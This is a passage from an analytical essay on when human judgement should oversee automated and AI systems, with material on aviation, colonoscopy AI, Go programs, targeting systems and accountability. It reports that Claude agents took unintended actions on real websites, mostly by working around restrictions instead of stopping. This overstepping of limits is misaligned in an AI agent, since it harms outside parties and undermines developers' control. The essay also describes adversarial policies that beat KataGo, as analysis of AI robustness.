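The last task reproduced the kind of failure that began the Air France accident. Fourteen of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half of the 16 set off the warning between four and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures. If so, more hours of the same training would not help much.

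The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The researchers also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that skill fades when people stop following what the automation does. But pilots who are less attentive in general would show the same pattern.

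A 2025 medical study by Budzyń and colleagues compared how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, before and after their clinics introduced an AI that helps to spot them. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If lost skill caused the drop, doctors who had come to rely on the AI were missing adenomas in six more of every hundred patients.

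Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, set out the objections to the study. It covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. It did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although real loss of skill should reduce both. But with so few doctors, the study could have missed a real fall in either.

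The detection rate could fall without doctors losing any skill if the mix of patients changed. Suppose doctors consistently find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If the proportion of older patients fell from 67% to 37%, the overall rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A change that large would probably be noticed, but a smaller one could account for part of the drop.

In 2026, Margondai and colleagues still described the field evidence as one contested observational study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that an older technology, the calculator, improved students' skills instead of eroding them. But students with calculators still had to decide what to calculate, whereas current AI can do the whole task.

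People may also never acquire the skill. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that professionals increasingly supervise work they could not do themselves, while AI takes over the junior jobs where people used to learn to judge it. They admit that the data on junior jobs are still unclear. If they are right, the results of today's human-AI teams, which have experienced reviewers, overstate how well future teams will do. Bainbridge had a similar fear about industrial plants.

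### Tools that keep the expert in practice

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, the economist who applied the O-ring model to automation, and James Manyika, a Google executive, draw a different lesson from Air France 447. They argue that the autopilot was a good automation tool but a poor collaborator, because it did everything until it could no longer fly the plane, then handed a startled crew the controls along with many warnings.

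They prefer tools that are useful only in the hands of an expert, such as a stethoscope. Their example from flying is the head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot during a manual landing. If the display fails, the pilot is already flying the aircraft. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the aircraft lands itself. The difference may be partly due to weather, if crews use automatic landing mostly in poor visibility.

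Such a tool avoids having an unpractised person take over, because the person never stops doing the work. But it gives up most of the savings from automation, and its benefit depends on the expert still being good enough to improve the result.

Autor and Manyika's medical evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a study of 2,133 cases in which doctors with AI got 15% to 20% more cases right than AI alone, and say the doctors reviewed the AI's suggestions. This appears to be the study by Zöller and others mentioned earlier, which calculated joint answers by combining separate human and AI diagnoses. It is evidence that human opinions contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a doctor who sees the AI's answer will use it well.

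They also write that a doctor working with Google's AMIE system outscored a doctor working alone on 30 of 32 measures. That score comes from Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues' *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2025), which tested AMIE by itself against doctors in text conversations with actors playing patients, so the result favours the AI alone.

Autor and Manyika accept that collaboration is not inherently better, and that it would be ridiculous to have someone pilot an office lift. They argue for collaboration where full automation is not yet achievable, which they expected to remain the case for most of the next decade. They give good advice on designing tools for that period, but they don't say whom to trust where an AI already outperforms the experts who would use it.

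### Unfamiliar and hostile cases

Most arguments for keeping human judgement depend on the claim that results will be better with a person than without one, so evidence can refute them. One such argument is that people cope better than AI with situations unlike anything in its training. The clearest support for this comes from the board game Go.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat it. The second program loses to amateurs, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during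 play.

The weakness was hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three remedies: training on positions that contain such rings, training in repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which won with another version of the ring.

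A system can therefore be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a good amateur would foresee. A person watching KataGo could have flagged the ring. The argument for keeping human judgement is strongest in work such as fraud detection and computer security, where opponents search for weaknesses and can exploit the same one many times.

Still, it took a computer program to find this method, and a person on guard would have to recognise an attack they had never seen. Go players can see the whole board and have time to think, while a bank's fraud team may see only a score. People also have weaknesses, which fraudsters exploited before AI existed. A different kind of AI that looks for unusual cases might detect attacks better than a tired employee, though the Go results suggest that its designers should expect attackers to find gaps in it too.

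### Goals and knowledge the system lacks

A person may also know about something important that nobody included in the system's goals. For example, a judge may release a single parent for the sake of the children. The same problem arises with AI agents, which act in the world and can break limits that a person would take for granted.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact to be minimal, but *The Business Times* reported that police in one affected city called a two-month delay in finding and reporting a case "unacceptable".

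These incidents show that an agent can pursue its assigned task in ways its developers did not want, even at a company that studies such behaviour. Without the total number of tasks, they don't show how often this happens. They also provide little evidence on whether having a person approve each step would help, since an agent takes many steps and most are harmless. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents harm to outside websites without relying on anyone's attention. Human approval makes more sense for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or filing an official report.

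A related argument is that experts use information that isn't in the data. Autor and Manyika list context, tacit knowledge and the ability to weigh consequences that the data leave out. The best evidence for this is the clinical history that helped the radiologists, but what New York's judges learned in the courtroom seems to have made their decisions worse. Experts who have extra information should be able to add it to the file, where an AI can use it. Whether they should also make the final decision depends on how well they weigh that information against everything else.

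### A reserve of skill

An organisation might also keep skilled people in case the system stops working. They could be useful even if they do not improve the AI's ordinary decisions, because they only need to do better than nothing during a failure. Their value as a backup depends on how often the system fails.

If a clinic does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is out of service for 1% of them, doctors will do 100 without it. If the six-point fall in the Budzyń study was entirely due to lost skill, they will miss adenomas in about six more of those patients than if they had stayed in practice. If the AI raises detection by one percentage point in the other 9,900 procedures, it will find adenomas in 99 more patients. The AI would have to be unavailable for about one procedure in seven before the extra misses outnumbered the extra detections.

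A loss of skill is harder to justify if the AI adds little. Margondai and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which the same class of AI did not improve detection at all, and in that situation any loss of skill would be a net harm. A loss of skill is also harder to justify if one fault can disable the system in every hospital at once, because patients could not go elsewhere.

An organisation can maintain a reserve without having a human review every case. A clinic could do a random share of procedures without AI to keep its doctors in practice and measure whether their skill was falling. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Simulators can help with rarer failures, but only if the exercises are unpredictable. BEA found that pilots usually knew roughly what was coming in the simulator, so they did not experience the surprise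 that overwhelmed the Air France crew.

None of these measures would help if the emergency gave people only a few seconds to respond.

### Who answers for the decision

Accountability can be a reason to keep a person involved even if that person makes the results worse. If a decision takes away someone's freedom or life, many people want the decision-maker to be a human who can explain it and face consequences if it was wrong. Bainbridge similarly predicted in 1983 that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component.

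The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows that having a human make the decision may not be enough to prevent an accident. The strike killed about 120 children at the school during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In that war, Maven, a military targeting system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

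The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

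Each disputed cause would mean something different for human oversight. If the intelligence was out of date, a person could not have corrected it by reading the same file carefully. If officers ignored warnings, human judgement failed. If they relied too much on the AI, they may have had too little time or too little reason to question it. The pace alone does not prove that they had too little time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for one person, but 50 people on duty at all times could have spent 72 minutes on each.

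Whatever the cause, having a human make the final decision did not produce a public account of who was responsible. Such an account would require records of what the person saw, how long they had to decide and what they could have refused, and an investigator with the power to publish those records. Airlines and car makers could learn from the official reports on Air France 447 and the Uber crash because they contain this kind of detail.

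A nominal human role can even reduce accountability. Wilson and colleagues point out that European data-protection law gives people some rights, including a right to an explanation, only when a decision rests "solely on automated processing". An organisation may therefore escape the duties that come with these rights by adding a person who approves nearly everything. They also cite Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight lets public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. To tell real oversight from nominal oversight, Wilson and colleagues recommend studying what reviewers can see, when they can step in, how often they overrule the system, and whether doing so has any effect.

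Somebody can also be accountable for a system without judging each case. In Utah's acne pilot, Nolla can't disclaim liability for its AI even once doctors check only a sample of cases. A hospital could name a director who decides where an AI may work alone, can switch it off, and answers to patients when it fails. This protects patients better than a reviewer with no time to read the file, and lets the hospital use whichever arrangement results in the fewest harmful mistakes.

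Some people believe that a human being should make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison. They can hold this view consistently even if machines decide better, but following it would then lead to more wrong decisions. If a court's algorithm alone would be wrong in three cases out of 100 and its judges are wrong in five, keeping the judges means two more wrong decisions in every 100 cases, which harm defendants and victims who did not choose the arrangement.
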